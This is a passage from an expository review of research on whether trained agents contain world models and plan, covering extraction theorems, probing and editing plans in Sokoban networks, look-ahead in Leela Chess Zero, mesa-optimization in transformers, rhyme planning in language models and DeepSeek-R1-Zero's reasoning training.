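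Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so its worst-case $\delta$ was 1, a value for which the theorem guarantees nothing. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. The average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average failure rate to 0.04.

However, these agents were model-based by design. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and planned with them, and the procedure recovered the probabilities without access to the agents' internals. This is good evidence that the procedure works on agents that perform unevenly, but no evidence that an agent trained without a built-in model acquires one.

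*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the theorem that also covers agents that act partly at random. This version requires only a low average failure rate, measured over the same kind of bets. Its error bound has one part that shrinks as goals get longer and another that stays at least as large as the average failure rate. Longer goals therefore can't make up for frequent failures, although they can when the limit on failure holds for every goal.

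### Games, answers and forecasts

An agent whose goals all concern the next step does not need to know any transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues, who call such agents myopic, proved this as a separate theorem. A myopic agent only has to know which action is most likely to succeed immediately. Their proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so even a perfect one-step policy is compatible with any value of a given transition probability, from 0 to 1.

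In the example of one network trained on games, questions and forecasts, the theorem on long goals is the relevant one for the board games, because a move matters for what it leads to many moves later. The games roughly satisfy the theorem's assumptions about the environment if a new game starts whenever one ends and the opponent's style of play never changes. The assumption about goals is harder to satisfy, because training rewards the network only for winning. A network that could also lose on purpose, finish with as many pawns as possible or steer the game to any position on request would come much closer to satisfying it.

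An agent that pursues only one goal needs much less knowledge of its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for a single reward carries information about the environment equal to the number of states multiplied by the logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, just enough to record the best action in each state. The full dynamics of that environment consist of 100 probability distributions, one for each state-action pair.

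One-shot answers fall under the one-step theorem. When the network writes "408", the episode ends, and the network needed only to identify 408 as the best answer. If it writes out its working first, the episode has more steps, but the environment only adds each word to the page, so a complete model of the environment's dynamics would contain no arithmetic. The network may well contain a lot of information about multiplication, but neither theorem implies that it does.

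The forecaster develops a model for a different reason. Its reward depends directly on the probability it states, so training pushes it to predict events whether or not it could influence them. Nayebi proved that perfect yes-or-no bets at even odds don't generally reveal the underlying probabilities, because an agent would bet the same way on a 60 per cent chance as on a 90 per cent chance. Comparing the event with lotteries of various known odds does reveal them. A network that only has to say whether an event is more likely than not could therefore succeed with a cruder model than one scored on the exact probability it states.

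### Randomness and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes an agent that never acts at random and always sees the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, dropped both assumptions. For agents that can randomize, his proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices carry no information about the environment. He also showed that for agents that do not randomize, a much simpler family of goals is enough. Each goal has only two alternatives, such as landing in $s'$ several times in a row or missing it several times in a row.

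Surprisingly, Cifuentes's result for hidden states applies even if every state looks identical to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. With no time limit, it only has to get the opening bet right and can then wander at random until it happens to have made enough attempts. If the goals instead referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

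This seriously qualifies the phrase "long-horizon goals". Even at depth 101, the goals in the proof mostly test whether the agent can judge odds, so they are a good way to detect knowledge of the environment but a poor test of planning.

Nayebi's approach to hidden states is closer to a real agent's situation, because his bets concern future observations. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the agent should bet confidently one way after the first and the opposite way after the second. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must bet badly after at least one. To keep its failure rate low, the agent must therefore remember the difference, but only if the tests include bets that depend on it. For instance, a network trained on a mixture of tasks might need to remember which of two opponents it is facing, but have no reason to track anything that never affects its score.

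### World models in pieces

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that an imperfect agent cannot satisfy the assumption of one maximum failure rate for every goal as goals become arbitrarily deep, at least if it acts without randomness and considers only the current state and goal. The proof repeats a goal on which the agent falls short. If the agent achieves 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on one task, it achieves about 48 per cent on a goal that requires the task seven times in a row, and less than 10 per cent on one that requires it 22 times. With enough repetitions, the failure rate exceeds any maximum $\delta$ below 1.

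This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which fixes a maximum depth. But it undermines their suggestion that an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if its goals are long enough. An imperfect agent of this kind can't stay within any fixed failure rate on all goals at every depth. The extraction procedure is less vulnerable because it uses only a small set of special goals, which an agent might still be good at.

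Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. They construct goals for which the best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability, and ask whether the agent does well on them. The bets are now between exactly $r$ successes and exactly $r+1$. If the agent passes, its choices determine an estimate with

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \frac{1}{2(m+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P),$$

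where $m$ is again the number of attempts and $\delta$ must be below 0.5. For $P = 0.5$ and 50 attempts, a flawless agent's error is at most 0.01, compared with 0.07 under the 2025 bound. The advantage disappears quickly as the agent gets worse. At $\delta = 0.2$ the new bound is about 0.10 and the old one about 0.08.

The guarantee covers only the transitions that pass, and checking whether one passes requires its true probability, or a good estimate from a simulator or past data. The method is therefore suitable for auditing an agent in a familiar environment, but not for learning about an unfamiliar one. Some outside check seems unavoidable, because Lu and colleagues also proved that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An investigator who wrongly assumed the agent was competent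 could recover that false model.

The researchers illustrated this patchy knowledge in a maze with 625 states. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they put these at transitions that had passed, but it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. These agents, too, planned with an explicit model that the researchers had built from limited data, so the experiment shows how uneven knowledge affects a planner, but not how a trained network would represent what it knows.

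An agent trained on many tasks seems more likely to learn a fragmented model of its environment than a complete one. A chess-playing network might accurately predict replies in the positions that decide its games but be almost unable to predict what happens in positions it never reaches.

### When the environment changes

So far the goals have varied while the environment stayed the same. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) instead fixes the objective and varies the environment. It proves that an agent that keeps making good decisions across a large enough range of these changes must have learned a causal model, that is, a model of which variables influence which others and how strongly.

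Their example is a doctor who has to rank patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to learn its effects. To rank them well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the underlying diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. Likewise, each change in the theorem alters a variable directly, and the agent is told what has changed.

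The proof resembles the one that uses bets. The investigator mixes different changes in varying proportions and finds the mixture at which the agent's best decision switches. For almost all decision problems of this type, the points where an optimal agent switches determine the complete causal structure of everything that affects the outcome. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the estimated strengths of the causal links are slightly off, and weak links may be missing.

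Adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose infection and fever tend to appear together. Someone who can predict how both will develop after each available action can plan for any goal that involves them, without knowing which causes the other. But if patients start arriving who have already taken a new drug that suppresses fever, the planner also needs to know that infection causes fever and not the other way round. Richens and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show that an agent can succeed at many goals without such causal knowledge.

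The 2024 theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifications and predictions. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to agents that act on the world, but they did not prove this. In the mixed training example, the theorem therefore applies to questions and forecasts but not to games. For example, a forecaster that had to stay accurate after announced policy changes would need to know what causes what. If all its questions came from the same stable distribution, correlations could be enough.

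Training is also not guaranteed to produce an agent this adaptable. Richens and Everitt point out that the training data may not contain enough information to identify the causal model. In that case the agent cannot learn to adapt, however much reward it would get for adapting.

### Having a model and planning with it

All these theorems concern information that an investigator could extract from an agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model for any particular purpose, such as planning.

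An agent could pass every test in the proof by using a lookup table. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. The extraction procedure uses 50 thresholds for each combination, which makes about 100,000 bets. The table could store the right opening action for every bet, together with 380 entries that give the action to take in each state to reach each other state. Anyone could calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, even though the agent would never predict an outcome or compare two plans.

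No real agent could store a table for all composite goals, because their number grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent that handled the full range would have to compute its choices, and planning with a stored model is an obvious compact way to do that. This is the compression argument again, and it is open to the same doubts about whether gradient descent favours short programs. The theorems strengthen it only by showing that the agent would already contain the information a planner needs. To find out whether a network uses that information, researchers have to examine its internal computation, as they have done with networks trained to play games.

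We can learn even less about an agent's objective from the theorems. The procedure of Richens and colleagues works out the environment from a policy and a goal, so someone has to supply the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning instead works out the goal from a policy and an environment, while planning works out a policy from an environment and a goal. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant that still needs the goal as an input but assumes that the agent does well by the standard of its own predictions. This variant recovers those predictions, whether or not they are true.

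Suppose one agent adopts each goal it receives as its own objective, and another pursues each goal only because success earns a high score. If they bet the same way, the procedure recovers the same $M$ from both, even though their $U$ differs.

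## Do networks trained only to win games learn to plan?

Games are a good place to look for planning inside a network, because researchers know the rules and can work out in advance what a plan would have to contain. The most detailed work concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers generally use a version with four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 grid.

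In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. Their design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), carries a memory from one step to the next. The memory is a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each of three layers. Before each move, the network runs the same three layers three times, mostly updating each square's numbers from those of its neighbours. The network had no built-in search procedure, yet it rivalled agents with explicit planners, handled levels with more boxes than it had seen in training, and solved more levels when given extra time before its first move. This looked like planning, but a good enough set of rules might have produced the same behaviour.

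### Reading plans from activations

To find out which it was, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* and examined its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The network trained on 900,000 levels and then solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had never seen. The researchers used "planning" to mean something very close to the plan-evaluating strategy.

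The researchers guessed that the network would store a plan as two labels on each square. One label gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Either label can also be "never". Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after an episode had ended.

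They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from activations during the episode. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations for one square in one layer. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting "never". The researchers therefore used F1 scores, which are high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given label and is usually right when it assigns that label.

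Probes on the middle layer had F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) of 0.91 to 0.93 for the four directions of box pushes and 0.82 or 0.83 for the agent's own movements. Probes given the contents of the square instead of the activations scored 0 for three of the four directions. Even probes given a 3-by-3 patch of the board scored no more than about 0.42 on box pushes. The network had therefore mostly computed the routes before the probes were applied.

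The researchers also tested whether the network stored a list of upcoming moves. Probes used to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead did only a little better than probes given the board as input. The plan seems to specify routes but not when the agent will make each move.

When the researchers drew the labels on the board, they saw routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, until the routes met. In one level, the network's first route took a box down a corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from reaching another box. Within a few passes, the network replaced this route with a longer one that left the corridor open. In other levels, the network first routed two boxes to the same target, then rerouted one of them.

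Extra time improved the agent's plans. When the researchers made it stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 additional passes, the labels they decoded predicted what it later did more accurately. They also designed levels in which the obvious first push seals off a corridor with another box and target at the far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels with no extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do as well when it was 14 squares long. We'd expect this if the agent had to extend a route backward from the far end before the route could affect its first move.

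### Editing the plans

A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried changing the agent's plans. They made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the vector for the correct direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

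| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random vectors | Box goes the long way | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Some random vectors worked much better than others, so the smaller gaps, such as the one for boxes in the first layer, are weaker evidence. The results for the third layer are hard to explain unless the agent was using the labels. In the published examples, the decoded plan also changed to a complete new route, so the edits did more than alter the next move.

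Edits that added the right direction at one or two squares also let the agent solve levels from another set of 200, all of which it had failed without extra time. The labels became readable during the same period of training when the agent began to benefit from extra time.

### How the network builds and compares routes

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the mechanism in another DRC network. The network had 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square, and they found that 59 carried routes. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. When they erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

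The network builds a route roughly as follows:

1. It marks short pieces of route next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. It extends each piece one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. It continues in a straight line where it can, because the weights for going straight are larger than those for turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop the route. These spread back along it and erase its last few squares, which lets an alternative grow.
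4. If two routes would send a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

The researchers tested these steps by interfering with them. When they changed the negative numbers at obstacles to positive ones, the neighbouring part of the route stopped fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the channels for distant moves, and in 48.9 per cent in the channels for imminent ones. When they removed the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. They found the same main components in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

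Unlike Wentworth's "babble and prune", this procedure never lists complete plans. It also uses the same weights on every square and every pass, so the network can store it compactly.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the tree search, so it had to choose each move in one pass through its 15 layers. The network still achieved a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

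Leela's network learned to predict the moves that tree search favoured when an earlier version played, rather than learning directly from wins and losses. Any look-ahead inside it might therefore be a compressed copy of a search that engineers wrote, so Leela is weaker evidence than the Sokoban results that reward alone can produce planning.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate with a rook. If the network looks ahead, it should already have information about the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

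The researchers tested this by activation patching. They took the activations on one square from a run on a slightly altered board, put them into the original run, and measured how much less likely the correct move became. Patching the square where the player's second move would land (the rook's square in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in one of the later layers, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged only 0.55.

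They also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from the second move's destination back to the first's. Blocking that single link reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Blocking the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. A probe identified the second move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a similar probe on an untrained copy of the network.

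Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves. The researchers counted 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. *Searching for Search* had argued that a transformer must relearn a procedure in every layer that uses it, and something like this seems to have happened here. To test whether the network takes account of what the second move leads to, the researchers took puzzles with longer solutions and stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from that move's destination. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases.

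These findings all concern a single line of play in difficult tactical positions. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The way it looked ahead varied greatly with the position.

### Solutions that the network finds and discards

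Look-ahead does not always determine Leela's move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In one puzzle, the top move was a capture in the early layers, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and only the final output was the winning knight sacrifice. This sequence resembles a series of increasingly sophisticated rules of thumb. In many other puzzles, the winning move was the top move at an intermediate layer, but the network finally chose a different one. Using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

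The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles, where the earlier tests gave similar results with somewhat smaller effects. The network seems to fail because its late layers favour safe play. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the network played a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

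Pattern matching only partly explains how Leela plays, because the network also looks ahead, and this affects its output. It seems to combine look-ahead with general preferences that are usually sound. The bias from these preferences apparently acts after the network has found the right move, rather than preventing it from proposing that move.

A second output of the network estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose. An agent that tried both moves on the board and compared the estimates would have got those puzzles right. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that generates Leela's training data. On the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1 per cent of the weight, so the training criterion was not at fault.

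### Plans or an objective?

The evidence for the parts of the plan-evaluating strategy is much better in Sokoban than in chess.

| Part | Sokoban networks | Leela's network |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Direct evidence of part of one: weights that encode how a push moves a box and that block impossible moves | Direct evidence of heads that follow piece movements; a model of whole future positions is an inference |
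| Candidate plans | Direct evidence of several routes at once, which researchers can read and edit | Direct evidence of one future line; Cruz also found evidence of several |
| Scoring | Direct evidence that blocked routes weaken; reading route strength as a value estimate is an interpretation | No demonstration that the network scores lines before choosing |
| Choice | Direct evidence of competition between routes for a box; how the agent decides which box to push next is unexplained | Direct evidence that look-ahead affects the move; how the network weighs alternatives is unknown |

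Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment, and that such systems therefore exist. They base this on the network's planning procedure and on the strength of the routes, and they interpret that strength as something like a learned value function. If they are right, we should be able to say what the network values.

Bush and colleagues suggest that the search aims to connect boxes to targets by feasible routes. They gave their network levels with boxes and targets but no agent, so no action could earn reward. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although in some of these levels the routes later disappeared. A procedure that connects boxes to targets explains this better than one that estimates achievable reward, but a network that estimates reward could also do so badly in such an unusual situation.

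Taufeeque and colleagues penalized their agent 0.1 for every step during training, so a score based on reward should be lower for longer routes. But they found no such penalty in the route channels. The network normally chooses short routes because routes grow at a limited speed and the shorter one usually connects first. When the researchers edited the network's memory so that a 13-square route and a 7-square route each had only two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer one.

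In ordinary play, the route that connects first is nearly always the shortest one, so telling the two criteria apart required an artificial starting state. This is a small and harmless example of a network's selection criterion differing from its base objective.

Whether that criterion counts as a mesa-objective depends on how strictly we read the 2019 definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The network explicitly represents the targets, but the tendency to connect boxes to them is built into the weights that start and extend routes. Nobody has found a separate score, equivalent to $U$, that could be swapped for another to give the network a different task, such as keeping boxes away from targets. The Sokoban network seems to have a goal in the limited sense that it searches for ways to reach targets wherever they are on the board.

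Researchers have found that Leela represents future moves, but they have not found an objective that selects among them. Engineers trained its estimate of winning chances as a separate output, and the forgotten puzzles show that the move Leela chooses often conflicts with that estimate.

### How much does run-time planning add?

If games required planning at every move, an agent built to plan should play much worse without it. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* using MuZero, which learns a model of its environment and runs a tree search on it. MuZero uses the search to choose actions during training, to produce better choices for its policy network to imitate, and to choose actions after training. The researchers removed different combinations of these uses on eight tasks, including Sokoban, small-board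 Go, Atari games and simulated physical control.

On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the full agent scores 100, the median score was 46.7 with only one step of lookahead for learning and no search for choosing actions. Using deeper search only to improve the policy's training targets raised the median to 68.5, and using search only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7. An agent that used search for both purposes in training, but none afterwards, scored 90.3. In a separate comparison, search after training added 7.4 points. Only Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, gained strongly from it.

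Deep search was often unnecessary even during training. Looking two steps ahead produced reasonably good policies in Sokoban and Go. Search also did little to help agents in unfamiliar mazes. Even when a perfect simulator replaced the learned model, performance levelled off far below what direct training on those mazes would achieve.

Comparing more options could also make play worse. In Sokoban, the agent did much worse when the researchers had it expand every available action and take the one with the highest estimated value than when it followed its policy. The estimates seem to have been unreliable for actions that the policy rarely chose. Comparing value estimates would have solved most of Leela's forgotten puzzles, but it is not a safe general rule, because a planner that scores every option is exposed to errors in all of the scores.

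These results are good evidence that a trained policy can provide most of the benefit of an explicit search. They are weaker evidence against planning inside the policy, because removing the tree search does not change the network's own computation, and Leela's network looks ahead without any tree search. The gains from giving the DRC network extra time have a similar limitation. Taufeeque and colleagues report that in the 2019 work, showing the network its first observation ten times raised its solve rate by 4.7 per cent. That figure measures only the benefit of planning beyond whatever the network already does before each move.

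### One game at a time

Each of these networks trained on a single game, and their designs made planning easier to learn. The DRC's memory has the same layout as the Sokoban board, its updates move between neighbouring squares as boxes do, and its repeated passes suit a search that grows step by step. Sokoban also has obvious places to start a search at both ends, which many environments lack. Leela's designers gave its network a list, for every square, of the squares some piece could reach from it in one move, so part of the world model came with the input.

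Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a more standard design, a ResNet, and in a DRC agent that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man. They still consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The Sokoban results support part of the case for learned search. In terms of the budget model, 900,000 levels with different layouts could supply a great many instances within one game. This variety favored learning a search that works for any arrangement of walls, boxes and targets. But the goal was the same in every level, so training gave no advantage to a search that also accepts other kinds of goal, let alone one that would carry over to answering questions or forecasting.

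## What do training on prediction and training on question answering add?

The Sokoban networks learned everything from reward. Language models, which could do all three kinds of task in the mixed example, usually begin with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous amount of text. Developers then reward it for answering questions or finishing tasks.

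Training on prediction gives a network far more to learn from than training on question answering does. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives figures for both kinds of training. The base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, each of which came with the correct prediction. One of the reinforcement learning runs then used about 5.3 million answers, each graded essentially as right or wrong. A grade of "wrong" on a long answer doesn't identify the faulty step or supply a better one.

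Before it receives any reward, the pretrained network has learned a lot about how proofs continue, what programs print and how people respond to bad news, whether or not it will ever be rewarded for knowing this. This knowledge is much of what a planner needs in $M$. Pretraining also provides a good deal of the task-specific knowledge that makes search useful, even for tasks nobody has thought of yet.

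Pretraining puts less pressure on the network to plan with what it knows. The next token always comes from the original document, so a network that predicts a poor start to a sentence never has to finish that sentence. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) suggest that models may face more pressure to plan in reinforcement learning, where they must continue from their own earlier outputs.

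### A learning algorithm inside the network

Training on prediction alone can still produce something like a mesa-optimizer, as von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) found in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained small transformers to predict sequences from simple dynamical systems. In the simplest kind, each observation $s_t$ is a list of numbers, and the next is roughly $W s_t$, where $W$ is a matrix that is fixed within each sequence but differs between sequences. The network therefore can't memorize $W$ and has to work it out from the observations so far.

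The standard way to do this is least squares, which looks for the matrix $\Phi$ that would have predicted the past observations with the smallest squared error:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \left\|s_{i+1} - \Phi s_i\right\|^2.$$

The prediction is then $\Phi s_t$. Suppose the observations are single numbers, and the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4. Starting from $\Phi = 0$ with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on $L_t$ changes $\Phi$ to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The predictions for the next number are 4, 6 and 7, which approach the correct answer of 8. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can carry out one step of this gradient descent. The network's parameters stay fixed during the step, and $\Phi$ exists only implicitly in its activations.

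They then looked for this algorithm in trained networks. Fitting $\Phi$ requires pairs of consecutive observations, but the network receives observations one at a time. Linear probes showed that the first layer copies each observation to the next position, where the probes could recover it almost perfectly. In systems with hidden variables, where one observation isn't enough to predict the next, the probes could recover several earlier observations.

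Networks with one simplified attention layer matched gradient descent almost exactly. Their parameters had the pattern that the proof predicts, and their errors were the same as those of a single gradient step. The evidence is less direct for standard transformers with seven attention layers. Probes predicted the next observation better from later layers than from earlier ones, as expected if each layer improves the fit. The networks' errors also fell with sequence length in almost the same way as those of a theoretical algorithm that takes one step per layer. That algorithm was tuned to predict well rather than to imitate the networks, so the match is stronger evidence than a fitted curve would be, although two different algorithms can make similar errors.

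The researchers also considered a simpler explanation, that the network finds the most similar past observation and copies what came after it. This lookup depends on strongly nonlinear attention. But when the observations contained enough numbers, the researchers could replace any one attention layer after the first with a linear version and lose very little accuracy.

### An optimizer with a fixed loss

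A serious objection to calling such a network an optimizer is that it contains a procedure for reducing squared error, but nothing that could take a different loss and reduce that instead. For the numbers 1, 1 and 10, the single guess that minimizes squared error is their average, 4, while the guess that minimizes absolute error is 1. A program that computes averages always returns 4 for these numbers, and nobody can make it minimize absolute error by giving it a different goal. According to this objection, if an optimizer doesn't have to be redirectable in this way, any program counts as one, just as even a brick has a behavioural objective.

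This seems right about the objective but too dismissive of the mechanism. Nobody who investigated a brick would find it improving a candidate solution step by step. Von Oswald and colleagues tested a specific hypothesis about the steps that could have failed. The procedure also works outside its training task. When they gave the trained networks a series of labeled inputs followed by a new input to label, the errors fell as the number of examples grew.

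The same experiment shows how rigid the procedure is. The first layer kept pairing every item with the next one, including each label with the unrelated input that followed. The network still fit its pairs competently, but with $n$ examples, $n-1$ of the pairs were spurious, which made its predictions worse.

The inner loss is therefore a mesa-objective only in a weak sense. Its form stays fixed while its data change with the sequence, much as the aim in Sokoban stays the same while the targets move between levels. A plan-evaluating agent needs a $U$ that depends on the task description $c$. A network that could switch between three built-in losses on request would be an intermediate case, and no obvious number of losses would make it a general optimizer. Von Oswald's networks also score how well a rule fits past data, whereas a planner scores the outcomes its actions would lead to.

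### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models give better evidence of choosing a future output and preparing for it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

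To test whether the model used these features, the researchers changed them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. Inserting a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", made the model more likely to end the line with that word. Steering had this effect only when applied at the line break. When they inserted the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases.

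The chosen word also affected the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. This resembles planning backward from a goal, as the Sokoban networks did when they extended routes from the targets. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may sometimes write a line without planning its last word, or their method may miss some plans.

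Claude 3.5 Haiku had already finished training when it was studied, so we can't tell from this study whether the habit came from prediction or from later training. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models, including base versions that had not been trained to follow instructions. They took the average difference in activations between lines with two different rhymes and added it at one position at the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme in all the models, though less reliably in the weakest. Prediction alone therefore seems enough for a simple version of the habit, and instruction training generally strengthened it.

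How much models shape a line to lead to the chosen word is less clear. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what remained. It produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have made that rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters towards a new rhyme, then compared the line each model wrote with its original line. With the steering still on, the model was no more likely to reach the new rhyme from the new line than from the old one. The continued steering may have hidden a small effect of the words themselves, but the result is still evidence against much preparation in those models.

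They did find that models prepare over shorter distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model has active features for "accountant" before it writes "an". Suppressing such features made the correct article less likely. They conclude that models acquire planning abilities piecemeal, depending on how much each one reduces the training loss, and that no single mechanism produces all of them. Maar and colleagues similarly found that the attention heads most important for rhymes in one model did little when it answered questions. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) adds that where planning information is located depends on a model's size and architecture.

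None of this shows a model comparing plans. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both candidates, but nobody has found the model composing a line for each, scoring both and keeping the better one. The model may just use the word with the stronger activation. As with Leela's future moves, we know that the network represents a later step and that this affects earlier steps, but we don't know of any objective used to choose the later step.

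### Proposing, testing and abandoning

A model that reasons in writing can make the comparison in its text. DeepSeek-AI trained the model R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The questions came from mathematics, coding and logic, where a program could check the answers. The model had to write its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. It received one reward for a correct answer and another for using the format, and neither depended on the content of the reasoning.

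For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. The training method compared each response's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all 16 use the right format, each correct response gets a score of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If responses in which the model checks its work are correct more often, checking will become more common, even though no one has asked for it or defined it.

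During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its responses became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one response, the model stopped partway through the algebra for an equation with nested square roots and started again from the original equation.

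Counting words is a crude way to measure this, since a model can write "wait" and then carry on exactly as before. A worked solution that the company used as training data for its later model, R1, gives a better idea of the method. The problem comes down to finding a positive whole number $n$ for which $n^4 + 289$ is a perfect square, $m^2$. The solution proceeds as follows:

1. It rewrites the condition as $(m - n^2)(m + n^2) = 289$ and lists the two ways to factor 289, as 1 × 289 and 17 × 17.
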